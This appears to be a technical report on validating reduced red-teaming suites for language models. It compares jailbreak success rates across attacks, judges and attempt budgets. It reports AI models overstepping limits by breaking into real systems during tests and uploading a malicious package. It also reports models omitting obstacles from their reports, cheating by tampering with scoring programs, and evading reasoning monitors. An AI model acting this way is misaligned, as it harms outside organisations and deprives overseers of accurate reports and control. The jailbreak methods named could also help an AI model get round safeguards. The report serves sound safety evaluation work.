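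Choices carried over better between related models. When the procedure learned on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, it succeeded 87% of the time on the 27-billion version, 2 percentage points less than when it learned on the larger model. New subject matter also made little difference. When the procedure learned on requests from five fields, such as finance and healthcare, and attacked with requests from a sixth, its average success rate changed by at most about 6 points.

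The choice of attack can also change the models' vulnerability ranking. He, Wen and colleagues (*Fair ASR*, 2026) ran 11 attacks on five models with 200 requests from HarmBench. The table gives the success rates of four attacks on three of the models.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenarios (DeepInception) | 56.5% | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Encoded requests (CipherChat) | 84.5% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
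| Many random variations (Best-of-N) | 96.0% | 93.0% | 54.5% |
| Repeated rewriting (ReNeLLM) | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

A different one of the three models is safest under each of the first three attacks. A suite that uses only one of these attacks would therefore produce a ranking that does not hold under the other two, and a subset that reproduced that ranking perfectly would have the same problem.

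ReNeLLM is the strongest attack in the table but the least useful for ranking, because its success rates on all five models lie between 97.0% and 99.5%, a difference of five requests out of 200. Choosing attacks only for their strength can fill a subset with probes that nearly every model fails.

### A different judge

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an experiment with eight attacks, three small open models, 50 requests and three judges. The first judge is a keyword rule that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second is a trained classifier. The third is a Qwen3 language model that uses the criteria of StrongREJECT, a published scoring guide, to assess whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

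| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Automated prompt refinement (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 just translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counts it as a success. Persuasion rises from seventh under the keyword rule to first under the Qwen3 judge. Over all eight attacks, the two rankings have a Spearman's rho of about −0.46. With only eight attacks, the negative correlation could be chance, but there is no sign of agreement. A tester who used the keyword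 rule to choose the strongest attacks for a preset would start with translation, the weakest attack under the Qwen3 judge.

The order of the models was more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable under every judge, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2. Averaging over several attacks seems to have helped, because individual attacks gave less consistent results. With PAIR alone, Llama 2 was the most vulnerable of the three according to the classifier and the least vulnerable according to the Qwen3 judge. A small subset containing only PAIR probes could have ranked Llama 2 just as differently depending on the judge. Three models are too few to show how often this happens.

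Judges that agree on single responses can also disagree after repeated sampling. When Llama 2 answered each of the 50 requests once, with no attack, the success rate was zero under all three judges. The researchers then collected 100 responses to each request and counted a request as successful if the judge marked any response as a success. The rate was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. The keyword rule counted some incoherent text that contained words from the request.

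### A different number of attempts

In the same study, changing the limits on responses per request reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. Under the original limits, a fictional-scenario attack got one response and succeeded 32% of the time, while a rewriting attack got up to 25 and succeeded 64% of the time. When both got up to five, the fictional-scenario attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole change.

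He and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they counted every call to the target model and gave the attacks equal budgets. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an attack that uses a language model to refine its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. That lead is only nine requests out of 200 and might not hold up if the experiment were repeated, but TAP's early advantage had clearly gone.

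These reversals concern attacks, but extra attempts can also reorder models, as they did with Llama and Qwen in Angell and colleagues' experiment. The number of attempts affects which probes have high discrimination, too. Suppose a tester compares two models on two probes and attempts are independent:

| Chance of an unsafe response per attempt | At least one in 1 attempt | At least one in 100 attempts |
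|---|---|---|
| Probe X: 50% for model A, 5% for model B | 50% and 5% | 100% and 99.4% |
| Probe Y: 1% for model A, 0.05% for model B | 1% and 0.05% | 63% and 5% |

Probe X separates the models well with one attempt but is useless with 100, while the reverse is true of probe Y. A selection method that uses single responses would keep X and drop Y, which is the wrong choice for a test that allows 100 attempts.

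### A sample in a misleading order

Shukla and colleagues also show that testing on a small sample can lead to a very poor choice of attack. A simple way to find the best of 70 attacks is to try them all on a few requests and keep the most successful one. With 9,036 requests and an average of one call per request, each attack can be tried on 129 requests. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack that did best on the first 129 requests succeeded only 5.1% of the time on the test set. Thompson sampling, which updates its choice of attack as results come in, reached 67.2% with the requests in the same order.

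This was a worst case, because the researchers searched for an order in which the first 129 requests favoured a poor attack. They found one easily, but chance would almost never produce such an error. If two attacks succeed on 5% and 67% of all requests, the gap between their rates on 129 random requests has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the weaker attack would come out ahead only if the measured gap were off by more than 13 standard errors.

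The practical danger is therefore a non-random sample. A tester who runs the first 129 prompts in a file sorted by topic could get a result almost as misleading as this one. Shuffling the file first would prevent this.

### Worse on two tests

A subset of tests could miss a regression that the full set detects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. On two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

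OpenAI noticed the change because it ran both tests. If there were 20 tests in all, a random subset of five would omit both 55% of the time, and a random subset of ten would omit both 24% of the time. An overall average could also hide the change, since a 10-point increase in the failure rate on two of the 20 tests raises the average by only one point.

The failure rate also depends on the setting. According to OpenAI, instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The same probes would therefore give different results for the same model with and without those instructions.

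### When simulated tests were real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told to find a piece of secret information on a target machine and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

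Anthropic regularly ran these tests before releasing models, so the probes were familiar and only the conditions had changed. Its pre-release testing gave no warning, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The full suite, run as intended, would also have lacked such an exercise, so the failure can't be attributed to using a subset.

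Anthropic identified two problems, recklessness and a biased reading of evidence. It had seen milder forms of both in earlier tests, but those tests didn't show how severe the problems could become.

Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three incidents in six test runs, or one run in 23,500. But when it later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. If a share q of tests creates the dangerous conditions and a model fails in a share p of those tests, its overall failure rate is q × p. The behaviour was apparently rare because q was tiny, not because p was. If q is zero for a test suite, repeated sampling will never reveal the failure.

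The 80% figure is an uncertain guide to real situations. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. This kind of failure can also occur without the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

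A judge that labels each run safe or unsafe would label all these incidents the same, although the models failed in different ways. Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this less plausible, the model still carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A probe that clearly states what is off limits would therefore miss many of Opus 4.7's failures.

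Testing under the right conditions doesn't help if the judge mislabels the results. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Anthropic has since added tests of this kind, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI also added a test after a cybersecurity incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes this test, which measures how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but it is little evidence of how models will behave in conditions that nobody has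 thought of yet.

### Writing probes from policies

Testers can also look for gaps before an incident occurs. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, generate probes from written safety rules. They used 16 policies from nine AI companies, along with prohibitions from four Chinese regulatory documents. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model splits each policy into single prohibitions and translates them into formal logic.
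2. The program links the people, objects and actions in these rules into a graph, and adds plausible connections that the policies don't mention.
3. It takes random walks through the graph, each of which produces an outline of a violation and may combine several rules.
4. A language model turns each outline into a prompt.

The resulting suite had at least one probe for every rule, and testers can trace each probe to the rule it tests. Generating 28,660 probes took less than five hours and cost $70.52, not counting the cost of running them on models and judging the responses.

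Lu and colleagues report the number of unsafe responses rather than the failure rate, because they want to find as many vulnerabilities as possible. Mistral-7B gave 13,722 unsafe responses to their probes and 2,850 to AIR-Bench 2024. But their suite has 28,660 prompts, and AIR-Bench has only 5,694. If they ran all of their prompts, Mistral-7B's failure rate was 48% on the new suite and 50% on AIR-Bench, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 13% and 24%. The new suite therefore produced more failures mainly because it was five times as big, and the counts don't show how many distinct failure modes it revealed.

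Changing the suite had little effect on the model rankings. Ranking the six tested models by the counts gave almost the same order as AIR-Bench, with a Spearman's rho of 0.94 under one judge and 0.89 under another. These were older models with very different failure rates, which made the rankings more likely to agree.

Covering every rule also doesn't guarantee covering every failure mode, since one rule can cover several and a single probe counts as covering the rule. About 7% of the generated prompts did not comply with the policies they were meant to test. The method produces only single prompts and depends on the quality of the policies. A policy might forbid breaking into real systems, but this method probably would not have turned that rule into an agent test with contradictory signs of whether the environment is simulated.

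### Attackers that adapt

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also starts from policies, but then adapts to the model under test. An attacker language model writes thousands of prompts for each of 14 hazard categories. The target answers each prompt five times, and the prompt counts as successful only if all five answers are unsafe. This rule favours reliable failures, because a prompt that elicits an unsafe answer 80% of the time passes only about a third of the time. The researchers then train the attacker to write prompts more like the successful ones.

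Training raised the attacker's average success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 21.1% to 48.4%. The number of categories in which it succeeded more than 10% of the time rose from nine to twelve. The attacker also found more varied failures, with the average number of distinct topics per category rising from 196 to 321. An attacker trained on nine of the categories also improved on the others.

Hu and colleagues then gave the target two rounds of safety training on successful attacks. They retrained the adaptive attacker after each round and left the other attacker unchanged.

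| Target model | Unchanged attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 21.1% | 48.4% |
| After one round | 17.5% | 42.1% |
| After two rounds | 13.7% | 39.4% |

The unchanged attacker lost about a third of its success rate and the adaptive one about a fifth. The two may have faced differently trained versions of the target, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an unchanging test can overstate how much safer a model has become. A fixed list of probes may overstate this even more, because a model trained on particular examples may have memorised them. Hu and colleagues warn of this possibility but did not measure it by rerunning the original prompts.

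### Comparing results over time

Renewing a suite makes it harder to tell whether models are improving. Suppose a tester used the unchanged attacker on the original model and the adaptive attacker on the version with two rounds of safety training. The reported rate would rise from 21.1% to 39.4%, although the model had become more resistant to both attackers. The increase has two parts:

39.4 − 21.1 = (39.4 − 48.4) + (48.4 − 21.1) = −9.0 + 27.3

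The model improved by 9.0 points, and the change of attacker added 27.3. To separate these two effects, the tester also has to run the renewed test on the old model, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn that model.

Changing the attacker also affects success rates much more than changing the model does. When Hu and colleagues gave eight models the same prompts, success rates ranged only from 19.8% to 29.9%. Results from different attackers therefore don't belong in the same ranking. Training a separate attacker for each model causes a similar problem, because a model's failure rate then depends partly on how well the training went. Such results are better for listing failures than for ranking models.

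A tester can keep some probes fixed to follow changes over time, add new ones to look for new failures, and report the two sets of results separately. The fixed probes will gradually become less informative as developers train models on them or on similar prompts. If the tester replaces a few at a time, each version of the suite shares enough probes with the last to be compared with it, but errors build up over a long chain of comparisons.

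Renewing the suite also complicates subset selection, because methods that rely on earlier results can't choose among new probes until the source models have answered them. With 72 source models and 28,660 new probes, that would take about two million judged responses, whereas a random subset can be chosen without any.

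## Presets in current use and how to validate one

Few presets in everyday use come from the selection methods that researchers have tested. Most leave out slow probes or reuse a selection from an earlier paper, and published comparisons with the full suite are hard to find.

### Shortening a garak run

By default, garak runs all of its active probes. The scanner has more than 190 of what it calls probes, each of which may send hundreds of prompts, and a default run can take 80,000 requests or more. Sent one at a time, these can take days or weeks, so garak's maintainers recommend sending up to 32 requests at once to models on remote servers. This shortens the run without dropping any probes, so a tester who is short of time but not money may not need a subset.

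Three settings reduce the number of requests:

| Setting | Default | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | All active ones | Chosen modules, risk tags or tiers, or the bundled "fast" configuration |
| Prompts per probe | Up to about 256 | Any lower cap |
| Responses per prompt | 5 | 2, the recommended minimum |

The maintainers advise against a single response per prompt because it can miss behaviour that appears only some of the time. If a prompt elicits a failure 10% of the time, two responses have a 19% chance of showing it and five have a 41% chance. They also warn in the guide that a lower prompt cap makes results less accurate, but they don't say by how much. With a very low cap, garak may not have the minimum of 30 results it needs to calculate a margin of error.

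Tiers are the nearest thing garak has to a preset based on importance. The maintainers put a probe in a higher tier if it indicates a security risk or tests resistance to attack. Requesting tier 2 on the command line selects tiers 1 and 2, and the overall score described in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* also leaves out tier 3 and below. These rules don't favour probes that separate one model from another, so a preset made of the top tiers is better suited to finding serious failures than to ranking models.

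Cutting probes can also make a model look safer in garak's reports. By default, the report scores each group of probes by its lowest-scoring probe, because the maintainers think averages hide too much. If the model behaves as before, dropping probes from a group can therefore raise the group's score but can't lower it.

Companies that build on garak add their own presets. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, which documents an auditing tool, describes a "lite" setting that runs only fast versions of the probes. The setting is on by default, and NVIDIA recommends it for iterative development. In garak's own documentation, "lite" only controls a warning that the run may not be very thorough. A tester who relies on either description should check the log to see which probes ran.

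Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a different way to shorten the test, which is to skip translation. The assessment can translate prompts into other languages, but this requires extra models that users on disconnected systems must download beforehand. Red Hat allows users to skip translation if they don't need to know whether the model's safety controls depend on language. That condition is sensible, but the shortened test can't detect failures that depend on language, such as a model refusing a request in English but granting it in Zulu, even if its ranking closely matches that of a full run.

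### AdvBench-50 and HarmBench-80

Researchers who develop attacks have their own customary subsets. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) used two of them. AdvBench-50 is a set of 50 requests from AdvBench, which they call representative, following earlier papers. HarmBench-80 is the 80 text requests in HarmBench's official validation split.

Reusing a subset lets researchers compare a new attack with published results and saves a lot of computation. Neither benefit depends on how well the subset reproduces a ranking.

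The published evidence is better for HarmBench-80. He and Li also ran the full HarmBench set and found consistent trends, which supports their conclusion about their attack but doesn't test whether the 80 requests rank models correctly. In Spagliardi and colleagues' study, 17 random HarmBench probes gave a rho of 0.92, which suggests that the 80 requests would rank a varied group of models correctly. However, those probes were plain requests, and an attack can change the order of the models.

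Unlike a random sample of 80, these 80 requests are a validation split, which researchers normally use to adjust a method before its final test. If they tune an attack on these requests and then report its success rate on the same ones, the rate will tend to be too high.

Both subsets are also small. If an attack succeeds on 80% of requests, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 random requests and 4.5 with 80. If two models differ by 5 points and disagree on a fifth of requests, 50 random requests would rank them correctly about 79% of the time, by the earlier formula for pairs. A difference of one or two points on AdvBench-50 is weak evidence that one model is more vulnerable, because a single request accounts for two points.

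Wu and colleagues' "Lite" benchmark for agents remains the best-tested of these presets, and even that one did little better than random subsets.

### A cheap screen, then confirmation

A preset can serve as the first stage of two-stage testing, where a small screen finds the cases that deserve a closer look and a larger test confirms them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working for the research organisation FAR.AI, used three stages in *AI Security Leaderboard* to search for universal jailbreaks. These are attacks that make a model comply with at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as explosives or cyberattacks.

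They had 1,500 attacks, four models, and 72 requests in each of five domains. Trying everything would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Instead, they tested each combination of attack, model and domain like this:

| Stage | Requests | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage took 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full number, and only combinations that passed it went any further.

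The early thresholds are low because later stages can remove weak attacks that get through, but can't bring back strong attacks that were dropped. If the eight requests are typical of the 72, an attack that works on exactly 54 of the 72 has only about a 2% chance of failing the first stage. An attack that works on a fifth of requests has a 6% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but then only a 0.1% chance of passing the second.

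For the same reason, the screen shouldn't be harder for an attack to pass than the final test. Timm and colleagues first ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort and planned to retest any promising attack at high effort. Models are generally harder to jailbreak at high effort, so screening at medium effort was unlikely to discard attacks that would have worked in the final test.

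Their procedure doesn't directly check the attacks that the screen discards. They could check a random sample of these by running them on all 72 requests. This would matter more for a screen with stricter thresholds.

Sending more requests also doesn't correct a biased judge. On 600 human-labelled responses, the automated judges missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful ones. The same judges decided all three stages, so an attack whose successes they tend to miss could fail at any stage.

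The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks at random, of which 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 18 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced red-teamer built the other 500 attacks, of which 385 were universal against Grok, 231 against Gemini and none against the other two models. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the share of attacks that were universal against Grok was 6% in the random set and 77% in the red-teamer's set.

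The two zeros do not rule out successful attacks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks would pass. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 300,000 working combinations could remain.

### Large and small gaps in 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, shows how much the size of the gap between models' scores matters when a suite is small. One of its 17 benchmarks ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

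OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each of the 25 scenarios contributes at most 4 points to a model's average. Gemini 3.8 Flash is 62 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so it must have cheated more often in at least 16 scenarios. Five scenarios chosen at random would include at least one of those 16 in 99.8% of draws, and would almost always put these two models in the right order.

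The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models is 3.3 points, less than a single scenario can add to the score. It could come entirely from one scenario in which a Claude model nearly always cheats. If so, a random subset of five scenarios would omit that scenario 80% of the time and show no difference.

Even the full suite ranks such models only roughly. According to Faisal, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches GPT-6.2 Astra at the low end and Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, at the high end. Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times, but more repeats would only measure the same 25 situations more precisely. A tester who needs to rank these models should add scenarios rather than remove any.

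### Validating a preset

To validate a preset, a tester needs full results for a good number of models, including some that played no part in choosing the probes. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the conclusion that the preset must preserve, and how closely. "Agrees with the full suite" is too vague. "Puts models at least 3 points apart in the right order 90% of the time" is something that a test can contradict, and so is "misses at most one failure mode in ten".
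2. Fix the judge, the system prompt and the number of attempts, then run the full suite twice on the models to be compared. Take the preset's results from one run and the full ranking from the other. If both come from one run, lucky responses count on both sides and make the agreement look better than it is.
3. Hold out the newest models and choose the probes using only the older ones. This imitates real use much better than a random split does.
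4. Compare the preset with 1,000 random subsets and 1,000 stratified subsets of the same size, scored in the same way. This takes no new responses, because the full results already contain every subset.
5. Report how often the preset orders pairs correctly at each size of gap, its results by category, the largest number of places that any model moves, and the failures it misses.
6. Write down in advance which results will require a full run.

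The choice of held-out models deserves as much thought as the choice of probes. Garak's maintainers face a similar problem when they choose models for calibrating its scores. They look for recent models in a range of sizes and allow at most two from one provider, but note that updating the group too often makes runs hard to compare. A limit on models per provider is useful in validation too, because ten versions of one model provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models.

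Comparing the preset with the random subsets in step 4 shows whether the selection method helped. A rho of 0.93 is unimpressive if 400 of the 1,000 random subsets scored higher. Comparing the preset with the stratified subsets then shows whether any advantage comes from the particular probes or just from covering every category.

When agreement is broken down by gap size, the figure for close pairs usually rests on only a few pairs. Suppose 12 held-out models form 66 pairs, only eight of which are less than 2 points apart, and the preset orders seven of those eight correctly. That is 88% agreement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to almost 100%, even if we treat the pairs as independent. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the preset orders close pairs reliably.

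Results by category can reveal changes that a total hides. Using the red-teamer's attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A preset that reproduced only the total would not show the improvement in biology.

The largest displacement catches a single bad error that a correlation absorbs, as in the earlier example where the fourth-safest model came first.

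The simplest way to report missed failures is to list the kinds of unsafe behaviour each held-out model showed in the full results and mark those the preset missed. A person should read at least one response behind each missed kind, since some will be errors in how responses were judged.

The conditions in step 6 are meant to stop testers from skipping the full run whenever they like the preset's result. Reasonable conditions include two candidates scoring too close together for the preset to separate reliably, a failure rate outside the range of the source models, a new judge or system prompt, and a set number of releases since the last full run.

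### A 350-probe design

No single selection rule does all of this well, so a tester might combine three. Suppose the full suite has 5,000 probes and a developer wants to test every release of a model. One design uses 350 probes each time, 7% of the full number:

| Part | Probes per release | How the tester chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 200 | By a validated selection method | Comparing models |
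| Severe | 50 | By expert judgement | Checking the worst failures every time |
| Fresh | 100 | At random from the other 4,750 | Estimating the overall failure rate and finding what the fixed probes miss |

The severe group should include probes that every source model passes if failing them would be serious enough, because the ranking method will have dropped those probes. The tester should also keep the fixed 250 private, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark items, so they don't end up in training data.

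The ranking should come from the 200 probes alone, because adding the severe ones would change the order in a way nobody has validated. According to the earlier formula, 200 random probes will order two models correctly at least 80% of the time when the models are 2 points apart and disagree on a tenth of the suite. The chosen 200 should do better than that on the newest models. If they don't, the tester can rank with a random 200 and skip the selection step.

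For the fresh probes, the tester can make an independent draw for each release or rotate through all 4,750 without repeats. With independent draws, the chance that a particular omitted probe stays unrun after 20 releases is

(1 − 100/4,750)²⁰ = 0.65

After 48 releases it is still 36%. To rotate, the tester shuffles the 4,750 probes once and tests the next hundred with each release, which covers them all in 48 releases. That takes about 11 months for a developer who tests a new version every week and 12 years for one who releases a model every quarter.

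Rotation never runs the full probe set on any one model. Release 4 may fail a probe that release 3 passed, but each probe runs only once every 48 releases. The fresh probes can reveal a widespread problem within a release or two, but a failure that only a few probes trigger could go unnoticed for a long time.

The random draw also makes it possible to estimate the failure rate on all 5,000 probes without bias, because the tester knows each probe's chance of being included. The fixed 250 are certain to run, so each counts once. Each of the others has a chance of 100 in 4,750, or 1 in 47.5. If a failure among the fresh probes counts as 47.5 failures, every omitted probe that would fail counts once on average, since it appears in one draw out of 47.5. The estimate is

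(F + 47.5 × R) / 5,000

where F is the number of failures among the fixed probes and R the number among the fresh ones.

Suppose 60 of the fixed probes and 4 of the fresh ones fail. The estimated failure rate is (60 + 190)/5,000, or 5%. Pooling all 350 probes would give 64/350, or 18%, because probes that models fail are heavily overrepresented in the fixed group. The formula also works with rotation, since the initial shuffle gives every probe the same chance of being among the 100 fresh probes for any given release.

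The estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 350 probes drawn entirely at random. It is less precise because 250 of the probes are fixed. To compare two models, the tester should give both the same fresh probes. If two releases get different draws, the standard error of the change is about 2.6 points, so a rise from 5% to 7% could easily be chance.

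If a fresh probe reveals a serious new failure, the tester will want to include it in every later run. This is fine as long as the weights change too. From the next release, that probe counts once, and the random draw comes from the remaining 4,749 probes.

Failures among the fresh probes can also trigger a full run. If about 4% of the omitted probes normally fail, the developer might decide in advance to run the whole suite whenever 10 or more of the 100 fresh probes fail. That would cause a false alarm in about 0.7% of releases. If the true rate tripled to 12%, the rule would catch it 77% of the time in the first release. The rule would be much less likely to catch a failure mode that affects ten probes out of 4,750, because it would barely change the total, so somebody should also read every fresh failure.

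The 7% figure counts probes, so the saving in money may be smaller. If each severe probe is an agent task that costs 20 times as much as an ordinary prompt, the design costs 22% as much as a full run. If one release in ten requires a full run, the average number of probes per release also rises, from 7% to 16% of the suite.

Choosing the 200 ranking probes also requires full results from earlier models. Collecting them for 40 models would take 200,000 responses. The design saves 4,650 responses per release, so it would take 43 releases without a full run to offset that number. A developer who already has those results saves responses from the first release. A developer without them would use fewer responses by starting with random probes and keeping the results from every full run until there are enough to choose the ranking probes.
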